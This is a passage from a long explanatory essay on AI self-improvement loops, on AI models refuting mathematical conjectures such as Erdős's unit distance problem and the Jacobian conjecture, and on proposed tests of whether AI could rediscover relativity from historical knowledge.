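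A scientist looking for a discovery needs one excellent solution, and doesn't care how bad the others are. Ordinary RL maximizes the average reward, which can favour safe attempts. TTT-Discover instead favours strategies with a high value of

(1/β) · log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose one strategy always scores 0.5, while another scores 0.9 once in ten attempts and 0.3 the rest of the time. The averages are 0.5 and 0.36, so ordinary RL would prefer the safe strategy. With β = 10, the formula gives 0.5 and 0.67, so TTT-Discover would prefer the risky one.

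TTT-Discover helped an openly available OpenAI model set new records for a few hundred dollars per problem. One record was on Erdős's question about how much two sets of numbers must overlap. AlphaEvolve had slightly lowered the best known upper limit, to about 0.38092, and TTT-Discover lowered it to about 0.38088. TTT-Discover also wrote programs for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones.

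Unlike most of the loops above, this method produced new results on problems where people had no answer key. However, it needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve, and many open questions have no such score. A proposed proof, for example, is usually just valid or invalid. The specialized model also has little use once the search is over. The researchers start again from the original model for each problem, so what the model learns on one doesn't carry over to the next.

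### AI systems that do AI research

AI companies now run a much larger loop, in which models help with the research that produces their successors. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that counts as led by Claude, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

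OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to research. According to Help Net Security (2026), people had to step in during more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

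Both companies chose their own definitions and measured themselves, so their figures aren't comparable and may be too high. The figures also show how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

A simple calculation suggests that these findings are compatible. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before. Research would go about 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. If researchers spent 30% of their time writing code, a model that instantly wrote 80% of it would make them only about 1.3 times as fast, because they would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and decide what the results mean.

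Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of work from outside the companies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and authors may judge a rival version of their own project harshly.

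Whether faster AI research keeps speeding itself up depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Suppose an outside investment makes an AI 10% better, and the better AI helps researchers improve it by a further 4%. If every improvement leads to another one 40% as large, the total gain approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 16.7%. The loop amplifies the investment, but continued progress requires more of it. If each improvement led to one at least as large, progress would continue without further investment. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback in AI research isn't yet self-sustaining.

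Their estimate doesn't rule out that the loop will become self-sustaining. The share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. On the same simple assumptions, a system that eliminated 90% of the work would make research overall ten times as fast. AI research also has an advantage over most sciences because researchers can train and test a small model within hours. But if the test scores don't track something that matters, the loop will improve little besides the scores.

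### Which loops have compounded

A self-improvement loop compounds if early gains enable later ones that the original system couldn't have reached directly. AlphaZero's loop compounded. AlphaProof's did too, because proving easier statements prepared it for harder ones. The Guide's 200 rounds are the clearest recent case in a language model, though the researchers' fitted curve predicts that progress will eventually level off.

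STaR's gains on addition built on each other for a while, until it ran out of questions it could solve. R-Zero got worse after three rounds. Absolute Zero's larger models were still improving when their training ended, so nobody knows where they would have stopped. The October 2025 loop that used a larger model's help ran for only 200 steps. AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini and DeepMind's discovery of a learning rule are each one turn of a loop, and TTT-Discover starts over with every problem. AI research has been through several generations of models, but people, money and computing power have also increased, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress the loop caused.

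The loops that lasted longest had exact rules and a verifier that the system couldn't fool. Most of them used problems whose answers people already knew or could easily check. None of them shows a model getting steadily better at finding mistakes in what people believe. The loops that came closest to finding new knowledge did so by searching extensively for solutions to one problem at a time.

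## Mathematical beliefs that AI has overturned

Between May and July 2026, AI models found counterexamples to three conjectures that had stood for 26 to 87 years. The counterexamples did not overturn any proved theorem. People's confidence in the conjectures had varied widely, as did the amount of help the models got in refuting them.

### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, since nearly every point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

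Erdős did better by using longer distances within the grid. If the points have whole-number coordinates, two points that differ by a in one direction and b in the other are √(a² + b²) apart. He therefore wanted a number that is the sum of two squares in many ways, such as 1105:

4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24² = 1105

Counting the reversed and negative versions, these sums give 32 directions, so every point far enough from the edge has 32 other points at a distance of √1105. Shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1 gives about 16n pairs of points that are 1 apart.

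To see why 1105 works, treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call these numbers Gaussian integers. 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each of those primes splits into two Gaussian factors:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)

13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

17 = (4 + i)(4 − i)

Multiplying one factor from each line always gives a point √1105 from the origin. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i)(4 + i) = 9 + 32i. There are eight ways to choose the factors, and rotating each product by quarter turns brings the total to 32 points.

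Another suitable prime would double the number of directions. But the next ones are 29, 37 and 41, and multiplying by these larger primes makes the distance longer, so the grid needs many more points before most of them have all their partners. The best choice gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. Since log log n keeps growing, though extremely slowly, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that this limitation applies to every arrangement, so that the maximum number of pairs is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that tends to zero as n grows.

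OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer number systems called algebraic number fields, in which one ordinary prime can split into many pairs of factors. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues uses only the prime 101. If it splits into f pairs, choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations without using a larger prime. (Strictly, the factors are sets of numbers called ideals, and part of the proof shows that enough combinations correspond to actual numbers.) The construction starts with points in a space of 2f dimensions and projects them onto the plane so that the chosen distances remain equal to 1.

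Larger fields usually have a drawback that would cancel the gain. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s guarantees an endless tower of fields in which this drawback stays bounded. So for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

The simplified proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, tightened every step and raised δ to 0.014. The upper bound from 1984 is n^(4/3), so the true exponent lies between about 1.014 and 1.333. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, has since used computer optimization to search for better values of Sawin's parameters, though he says he is not a specialist in this kind of number theory.

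Sawin also explains in the companion paper why people who thought of number fields might have given up. Larger and larger sets of points from any one field give the same count as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. The improvement appears only if the field grows along with the number of points. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine authors, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from a changing family of fields, but he kept their degree (a measure of their size) bounded. He had thought of letting it grow, but found the idea scary because such constructions are hard to think through and often fail.

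### Why experiments could not have exposed the error

People use computers to search for point sets with many unit distances. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) describes one such search, which runs on graphics chips. A search of this kind could not have shown that Erdős was wrong.

ScienceAlert mentions a report that Sawin's result only starts to beat earlier arrangements at around 10^2,000,000 points, a number with two million digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The reported threshold is probably far too low. It roughly matches the size of the smallest point sets that Sawin's construction guarantees, but Erdős's grid still seems to be ahead at that size. The grid's extra exponent is usually estimated as 0.69 ÷ log log n (with natural logarithms), which is about 0.045 at that size, compared with Sawin's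 0.014. The grid's exponent doesn't fall to 0.014 until n has something like 10²¹ digits. This calculation is rough, and somebody may find a construction that overtakes the grid sooner, but it would have to be enormously better to do so at a number of points a computer could handle.

So for 80 years, every arrangement that anyone could draw or compute was consistent with the conjecture, and would have been even if the conjecture were false. The grid's long record therefore wasn't evidence for the conjecture, though some people took it that way.

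### How firmly people believed it, and who checked the proof

Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, writes that the conjecture was commonly believed, and that probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Mathematicians also had some indirect evidence for it. According to OpenAI, they had shown that the conjecture holds in some sense for "most" other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

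Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, says he had convinced himself that the unit distance conjecture was true. It implies a related conjecture by Erdős, about how few different distances n points can have, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had largely proved. Gowers took their result as a sign that somebody would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. His inference had some basis, because a true consequence makes a conjecture somewhat more likely, but a true consequence isn't strong evidence when it could easily be true even if the conjecture is false.

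Erdős consistently believed his conjecture, but was less dogmatic about it than some of his successors. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, notes that by 1995 Erdős was offering $500 for either a proof or a disproof.

After OpenAI's mathematicians examined the proof, they asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory. Litt writes that he was soon convinced. The group then simplified the argument considerably. Bloom calls the original proof completely valid but says people significantly improved it. The companion paper describes one part of the model's argument as "unnecessarily subtle".

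### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from the map's partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible in a small region around every point, but not necessarily overall. For example, the function e^z on the complex numbers has a derivative that is never zero, but it takes the same value again whenever z increases by 2πi. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant never repeats a value and has a polynomial inverse.

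Mathematicians usually date the conjecture to Ott-Heinrich Keller's work in 1939, though *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) reports that historians have found the same statement in an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus. Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century. It is unclear how firmly mathematicians believed it, but many had tried to prove it, and some had published proofs that turned out to be wrong. This suggests that they generally expected it to be true, though perhaps they were not as sure of it as they were of Erdős's conjecture.

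On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture was false. He had used the company's model Claude Fable 5, and he thanked it for working during the World Cup final. The counterexample takes three numbers x, y and z and produces these three:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. A direct calculation is long, but a substitution shortens it. Let u = 1 + xy and v = 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z. When x isn't zero, the map becomes

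F₁ = (u + u² − 2u³v) ÷ x²

F₂ = (2 + 4u − 6u²v) ÷ x

F₃ = 2xv

Taking the derivatives with respect to x, u and v, and expanding the determinant along the row for F₃, gives two pieces that almost cancel:

(−12u²v − 8u³v + 24u⁴v²) ÷ x³ + (4 + 12u²v + 8u³v − 24u⁴v²) ÷ x³ = 4 ÷ x³

Going from x, y and z to x, u and v contributes a further factor of x · (−x²/2) = −x³/2. Multiplying this by 4 ÷ x³ gives −2, so the determinant is −2 wherever x isn't zero. Because the determinant is a polynomial, it must also be −2 where x is zero.

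The conjecture therefore says that the map should be reversible, but two different points have the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4), F₁ is −1/4 and the other two are 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), 1 + xy is −1/2 and 4 + 3xy is also −1/2, so

F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map also sends a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same output. Because the output is the same for all three points, it can't be traced back to a single input, so the map has no inverse. Within about two days, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had also confirmed all of this with the proof checker Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

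Leaving the extra variables unchanged extends the map to four or more variables, so the conjecture is false for three or more. It is easy to prove for one variable and remains open for two.

It is not clear from the formula where it came from, but other people soon explained it. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits the first geometric explanation to a comment that Andy Jiang posted a day later, also with the help of AI. Terence Tao gives a more elementary version in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any one of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. But if a known pair changes only slightly, it is still clear which root belongs to the linear factor, so the multiplication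 is reversible nearby but not overall. In the remaining step, which Tao calls a miracle, two well-chosen restrictions make it possible to label the pairs of factors with exactly three free coordinates, which turns the multiplication into a polynomial map of the required kind.

### A conjecture about shipping costs

The third case is less famous and much easier to check. Suppose a warehouse has to send 15 tonnes to one customer, 10 to a second and 15 to a third. Planning is easier if it can split a shipment between routes. In 1999 Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Michel Goemans proved that any plan with split shipments can be converted into one that keeps every shipment whole, while increasing the load on any road by no more than the size of the largest shipment. Goemans then conjectured that this can always be done without raising the total cost.

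The theorem still stands, but the conjecture is false. In July 2026 Dmitry Rybin announced a counterexample he had obtained from ChatGPT. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) work through it in detail in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*. In the counterexample, each customer has a toll route and a free route. The split plan sends 10, 6 and 10 tonnes by the toll routes, at 2, 3 and 2 per tonne, and the rest by the free routes, for a total cost of 20 + 18 + 20 = 58.

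Keeping a shipment whole and sending it by its toll route costs 30 for any of the three customers. The largest shipment is 15 tonnes, so each road may carry up to 15 tonnes more than it did in the split plan. The free routes share three roads, and each road prevents a different pair of shipments from both going free. (The third shipment uses road A whichever route it takes.)

| Shared road | Load in the split plan | Limit | Pair of shipments going free | Load with that pair |
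|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 39 | First and second | 40 |
| B | 14 | 29 | First and third | 30 |
| C | 9 | 24 | Second and third | 25 |

Sending any two shipments free exceeds a limit by exactly one tonne. At most one can therefore go free, and the other two cost at least 60, which is more than 58. *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (2026) reports checking all eight ways to route the three shipments with a separate program.

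This belief was narrower than the other two. The conjecture goes back to a personal communication in January 2000 and mattered mainly to specialists in network optimization. They had proved it for several special kinds of demands and networks, which made it look plausible. The counterexample has only seven junctions, but it was hard to find. Ge and colleagues calculate that even with the right network and a restricted set of possible costs, only about one choice of numbers in 1.2 million works.

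They also turned this example into a method. They worked out which features of a network make the conjecture fail, gave the theory to ChatGPT, and asked it to continue. ChatGPT found counterexamples starting from 94 differently shaped networks. *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (2026) reports that another researcher, Muffatti, has used AI to disprove a related conjecture by Liu and Reis.

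### Two claims that need more care

Some people present a physics result from February 2026 as another overturned belief. Gluons are the particles that hold quarks together. Physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate the probabilities of different outcomes when gluons collide. Each gluon has a helicity, which is either plus or minus. According to a standard argument, at the simplest level of approximation, the amplitude for four or more gluons is zero if exactly one has minus helicity and the rest have plus.

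*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) finds an exception when the particles' momenta are lined up in a special way called half-collinear. The standard argument depends on choosing a convenient reference direction. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), a follow-up about gravity, explains that this choice makes some quantities in the calculation infinite in the half-collinear case, so the argument fails.

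The title overstates the correction, because the special alignment requires complex momenta or a version of spacetime with two time directions, and the amplitude is still zero for ordinary momenta. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (August 2026) derives the usual zero and mentions the exception alongside it. According to OpenAI, physicists had worked out the first cases by hand, GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the general formula, and another OpenAI model proved it. On that account, people had begun to doubt the old assumption before the AI contributed.

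In September 2026, OpenAI also announced a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and credited a model it hadn't released. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even if all 722 are correct, the number is little help in judging how often AI corrects people, because somebody would first have to pick out the manuscripts that contradict what experts believed.

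### Who chose the questions, and what the training contributed

People chose the question in all three refutations, but they differed in how much they pushed the model towards a disproof.

Rybin pushed ChatGPT hardest. His first prompt told it to construct a counterexample, so it never had to decide whether to doubt the conjecture. His next three prompts asked it to continue, then to base its strategy on a deeper understanding of the problem, and finally to stop settling for partial results. Ge and colleagues report that the model used computation to rule out thousands of candidates. It drew some general restrictions from those failures, but the public record doesn't show how these restrictions led to the final network. Ge and colleagues place the search somewhere between theory-guided work and blind trial and error.

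In the Jacobian case, Alpöge credited his friend Akhil Mathew with asking about the conjecture. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki's caution that the result didn't come from a one-line prompt. Anthropic has since said that the prompt included encouragement similar to what it used in later work on the Riemann zeta function, where most of the human input was messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these messages helped because the model was initially sceptical that it could make progress. It suggests that the model may have learned this scepticism from human writing about how hard open problems are and how limited AI is.

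If that explanation is right, even this case is an example of the problem that Wolf and other sceptics describe. The model had absorbed a mistaken belief about its own ability from people, and a person had to correct that belief before the model could correct people's mistakes.

The unit distance case is the best evidence against the sceptics. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that the AI-written prompt described the conjecture and required a complete solution to either prove or disprove it. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, read the model's reasoning and found that a significant majority of it went into constructing a counterexample to what nearly everyone believed. The model tried a vast range of ideas quickly, then became methodical once it reached the one that worked.

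Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes its model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it hadn't trained specifically for mathematics, and Science News adds that it used no special mathematical tools. Answering the question would also require knowing which problems the model trained on, what verifier scored it and how often the base model would have found the same proof, and neither source gives those details. Even less is public about the training behind the Jacobian and shipping results. So it is unclear whether OpenAI's model attempted a disproof because of its rewards or because of the text it was trained on.

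A later experiment suggests that OpenAI's model isn't the only one with this ability. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that runs many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro together and carries partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. With no internet access, it worked on the unit distance problem for 15 rounds and wrote a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. The developers reported this result themselves, the draft is unreviewed, and they knew the answer when they decided to run the test. If the result holds up, some of the ability that seems to come from special training may depend on how long and how systematically a model works on a problem.

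### Whether the models had original ideas

Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, says in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that the Jacobian counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are a lot of polynomials. Checking them all is hard for people but not for machines. He considers the result a significant achievement for AI, but the kind he would have expected from it, and a much smaller one than a proof would have been.

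He is right that finding one object can require less understanding than proving a statement about every object. But the comparison with checking polynomials one after another is misleading. By the formula Tao gives, the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find the example. Something must have narrowed the search a great deal, and *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* suggests a kind of intuition from machine learning combined with a lot of computation. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about a process that Anthropic hasn't described in much detail.

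Blumberg's other point, that the example teaches mathematicians little, was reasonable when he made it but is less so now. The formula explained almost nothing on its own, but by 23 July it had led other mathematicians to an infinite family of counterexamples and a geometric explanation. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) uses that explanation to build new counterexamples in every higher dimension, with Claude Fable 5 assisting in the proofs. Van den Essen (2026), who wrote a book on the conjecture in 2000, gives an elementary route to a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

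His objection applies much less to the unit distance problem. No single arrangement of points could refute a conjecture about what happens as n grows, so the model had to describe an infinite family of arrangements and prove a result about the whole family. Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Litt says the proof is the first result an AI has produced on its own that he finds exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of things to come. Gowers says he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

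Yet Gowers was also relieved. He had at first mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Bloom also found the result less astonishing once he learned that it was a counterexample, and even less so when he learned that it generalized Erdős's own construction.

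To make the comparison more precise, Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that experts would need to reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is only one bit of information but a very surprising one. A later hint might be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He suspects that the whole list would be fairly short, and that Guth and Katz's proof would have needed a much longer one. By that standard, the model's ideas were not especially deep, though they were original in the sense that nobody had put them together before. Gowers calls this speculation, and he doesn't expect the difference to protect mathematicians for long.

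Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the nine mathematicians could have found the counterexample a month earlier if someone had assembled them to look for one and they had spent as much time on it as they later spent on the model's solution. But she adds that nobody had any particular reason to do that without the model's proof. Bloom lists what one person would have needed: serious time for the problem, a willingness to disprove the conjecture, faith in other number fields, and enough knowledge of class field theory. Plenty of mathematicians met one or two of those conditions, but their belief that the conjecture was true kept them from organizing a search for counterexamples.

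This suggests that originality may be the wrong thing to look for in a correction. A model can overturn a belief by pursuing known ideas in a direction people had ruled out, even if none of those ideas is new. Wood and another of the nine, Victor Wang, also worry about who gets the credit in such cases. The model's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work, including a construction by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna that its reasoning had probably drawn on. A person who left out those references could claim never to have seen the work, but a model trained on the literature is in some sense familiar with all of it.

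The successes also provide little evidence of how often the method works. Litt observes that the best autonomous results have come from giving models whole lists of problems, of which they solved some. Wood points out that the published proof doesn't show all the times an AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. If a model refutes one famous conjecture and produces a hundred convincing but mistaken refutations of others, someone has to read them all to find the correct one.

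The contest to find elliptic curves of high rank has been harder for AI models. An elliptic curve has the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all of its solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, but nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank. The record was at least 29 until August 2026, when Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. People using AI have since examined roughly 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32, according to the 19 November 2026 entry in Quanta Magazine's online column *Transformation*.

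All the record curves come from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. One of the searchers, Samuel Li, has found several more geometric surfaces that work with it, so the search goes beyond repeating Elkies's calculation. But Lewis Combes, whose team found one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected a new record every week, which would have suggested that somebody had an unpublished method for reaching any rank. He now sees no hint that anyone, human or machine, has one. His collaborator Blair Butler thinks the question needs a new idea.

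This problem is less suited to AI than the Jacobian conjecture, which was a claim about every map and could be refuted by a single one. Neither finding a curve of higher rank nor failing to find one can show whether ranks have a limit.

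## Whether AI could overturn a scientific theory

A single map refuted the Jacobian conjecture, but evidence against a scientific theory is rarely so decisive, because people can usually save the theory by changing another assumption. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to that spot. In 1859 he proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury was also straying from its predicted path, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and the prediction was off because Newton's theory was wrong.

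To overturn a theory, an AI would have to recognize when an anomaly requires a new theory rather than an undiscovered object. Irregularities in Uranus's orbit led astronomers to Neptune, but those in Mercury's orbit, which some attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan, were later explained by general relativity. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that no AI has yet made a discovery in physics by successfully using a new principle or inventing a mathematical framework. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test whether AI can make such discoveries, using past discoveries and made-up laws.

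### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Researchers would train a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said success would be a sign of true artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Unlike the exams Wolf objects to, this test would require a model to depart from the ideas in its training text.

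But 1911 is a late cutoff for this test. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. Training data up to 1911 would include both papers. Zahavy thinks a language model can't make the jump to the 1907 idea, but a model trained on that idea could pass Hassabis's test without making the disputed jump. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would be more informative.

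Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes a later version, in which Hassabis would give a model the physics from before 1905 and ask it to come up with special relativity. He said current systems "clearly can't" do it. Here too, much of the answer was already in print. Hendrik Lorentz had published most of the equations by 1904, and Poincaré had suggested that no experiment could detect absolute motion.

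David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues set out a more careful version in May 2026. Experts would choose a breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and assemble what people knew before it. They would then describe the problems scientists faced at the time, while trying not to draw attention to clues that only hindsight makes important. The system could also request experiments, and a team acting as its research assistant would supply any result that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If an experiment was beyond the technology of the time, the system could design another, which the team would have to carry out.

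This would let the system interact with the world, which Silver's flat-Earth model could not do. To pass, it would have to produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed such a test. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) similarly notes that perhaps half a dozen people could have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. So a model that failed could still be a capable scientist, and might even overturn a less fundamental theory.

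### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla tried a small version of the test in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900, then gave it the observations that led to quantum theory and relativity. By his account, the model sometimes came close to the right ideas. It stated that light consists of definite quantities of energy and suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. He thought the model was too small to reason properly and saw only glimpses of intuition.

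Such statements are hard to judge, because a reader who knows the answer can find it in a vague sentence. A better test would be whether the model could get anything out of the idea. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light of frequency ν knocks electrons out of a metal with an energy of at most

E = hν − W

where h is Planck's constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape. A graph of E against ν should therefore be a straight line with the same slope for every metal. Robert Millikan confirmed this about a decade later. A model that derived the line from its own sentence about light would have done much more than one that only wrote the sentence.

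*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model of this kind. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Neither version of Hassabis's test works for it, because its training text includes both theories of relativity. The researchers instead measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Events after 1930 were more surprising to it, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

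They also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program from a few examples of Python, a language invented about 60 years later. Larger models did slightly better, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model saw a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that moves the letters back. This suggests that the model had some grasp of inverse operations, but inventing a theory would take far more than that.

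Later knowledge got into Talkie despite a filter for anachronisms. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated modern documents, or from introductions or footnotes that later editors added to old books. Levine and colleagues found that modern systems for transcribing scanned pages can also insert modern facts.

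The training that turned Talkie into a conversation partner was another source of modern influence. The researchers first trained it on material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it to favor whichever of its own responses Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better, and trained it on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles after this training.

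The scoring that passed on a harmless habit of writing lists could also pass on modern physics. If a modern model scored answers about light or gravity, it would presumably give higher scores to those that resembled Einstein's, and training would push the old-text model towards them. The old-text model might then produce relativity because its judge was trained on text about it. Levine and colleagues hope to use models trained on old text as judges, which would remove this problem but probably give worse judgements.

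If a model this small fails to find relativity, that doesn't show that it lacked the crucial idea, because even a small model trained on modern physics textbooks can't reliably carry out a long derivation. Researchers could check for this problem by giving the model Einstein's assumptions and asking it to derive the consequences. If it fails at that too, the original test measured its general ability rather than its capacity for new ideas.

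Making the models much larger may be difficult. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens. There is less text from before 1905, and ordinary machine transcription lowers its quality. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

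Reinforcement learning might make up for some of the missing text. Lean can check proofs without any information about physics, so practice on mathematics could improve a model's reasoning while revealing little about the twentieth century. The problems would still need to be chosen carefully, because a large number about curved four-dimensional spaces would hint strongly at general relativity.

### Worlds with invented laws

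It is much cheaper to use a modern model and disguise the question. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's usual terms. The model was probably trained on text about the discoveries, though, so it may recognize an answer it could not have invented.

Researchers can avoid this by making up the laws. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters known laws in 12 areas of physics to make 324 tasks. The model chooses experiments, a simulator returns the results, and the model then has to write down the hidden equation. In the harder tasks, the equation is part of a larger system, so the model has to work out the law from indirect measurements.

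Suppose gravity in one such world weakens with the distance to the power 2.5 instead of 2. Doubling the distance reduces the force to 1/2^2.5, or 17.7%, of what it was. If the second measurement can be off by 10% either way, the power could be anything from 2.36 to 2.65. With the same measurement error, comparing distances that differ by a factor of 100 narrows the range to between 2.48 and 2.52. A good experimenter would therefore choose the distant point, while one who measured only nearby points might conclude that the power was 2.4.

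According to Paper Notes' *NewtonBench*, a summary of the study, GPT-5 did best and found 75.9% of the equations overall, but only 40.3% in complex systems. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy was extremely sensitive to noise, and that letting the stronger models run code could make them worse. These models stopped exploring too early and settled for equations that fitted reasonably well.

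*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, 2026) tests AI models in 22 worlds, some with forces that change over time and others with invisible particles that resemble dark matter. A model proposes several rounds of experiments and sees how particles move, then has to explain the physics in words and write a program that predicts new motions. The best of eleven leading models passed only half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to uncover hidden structure.

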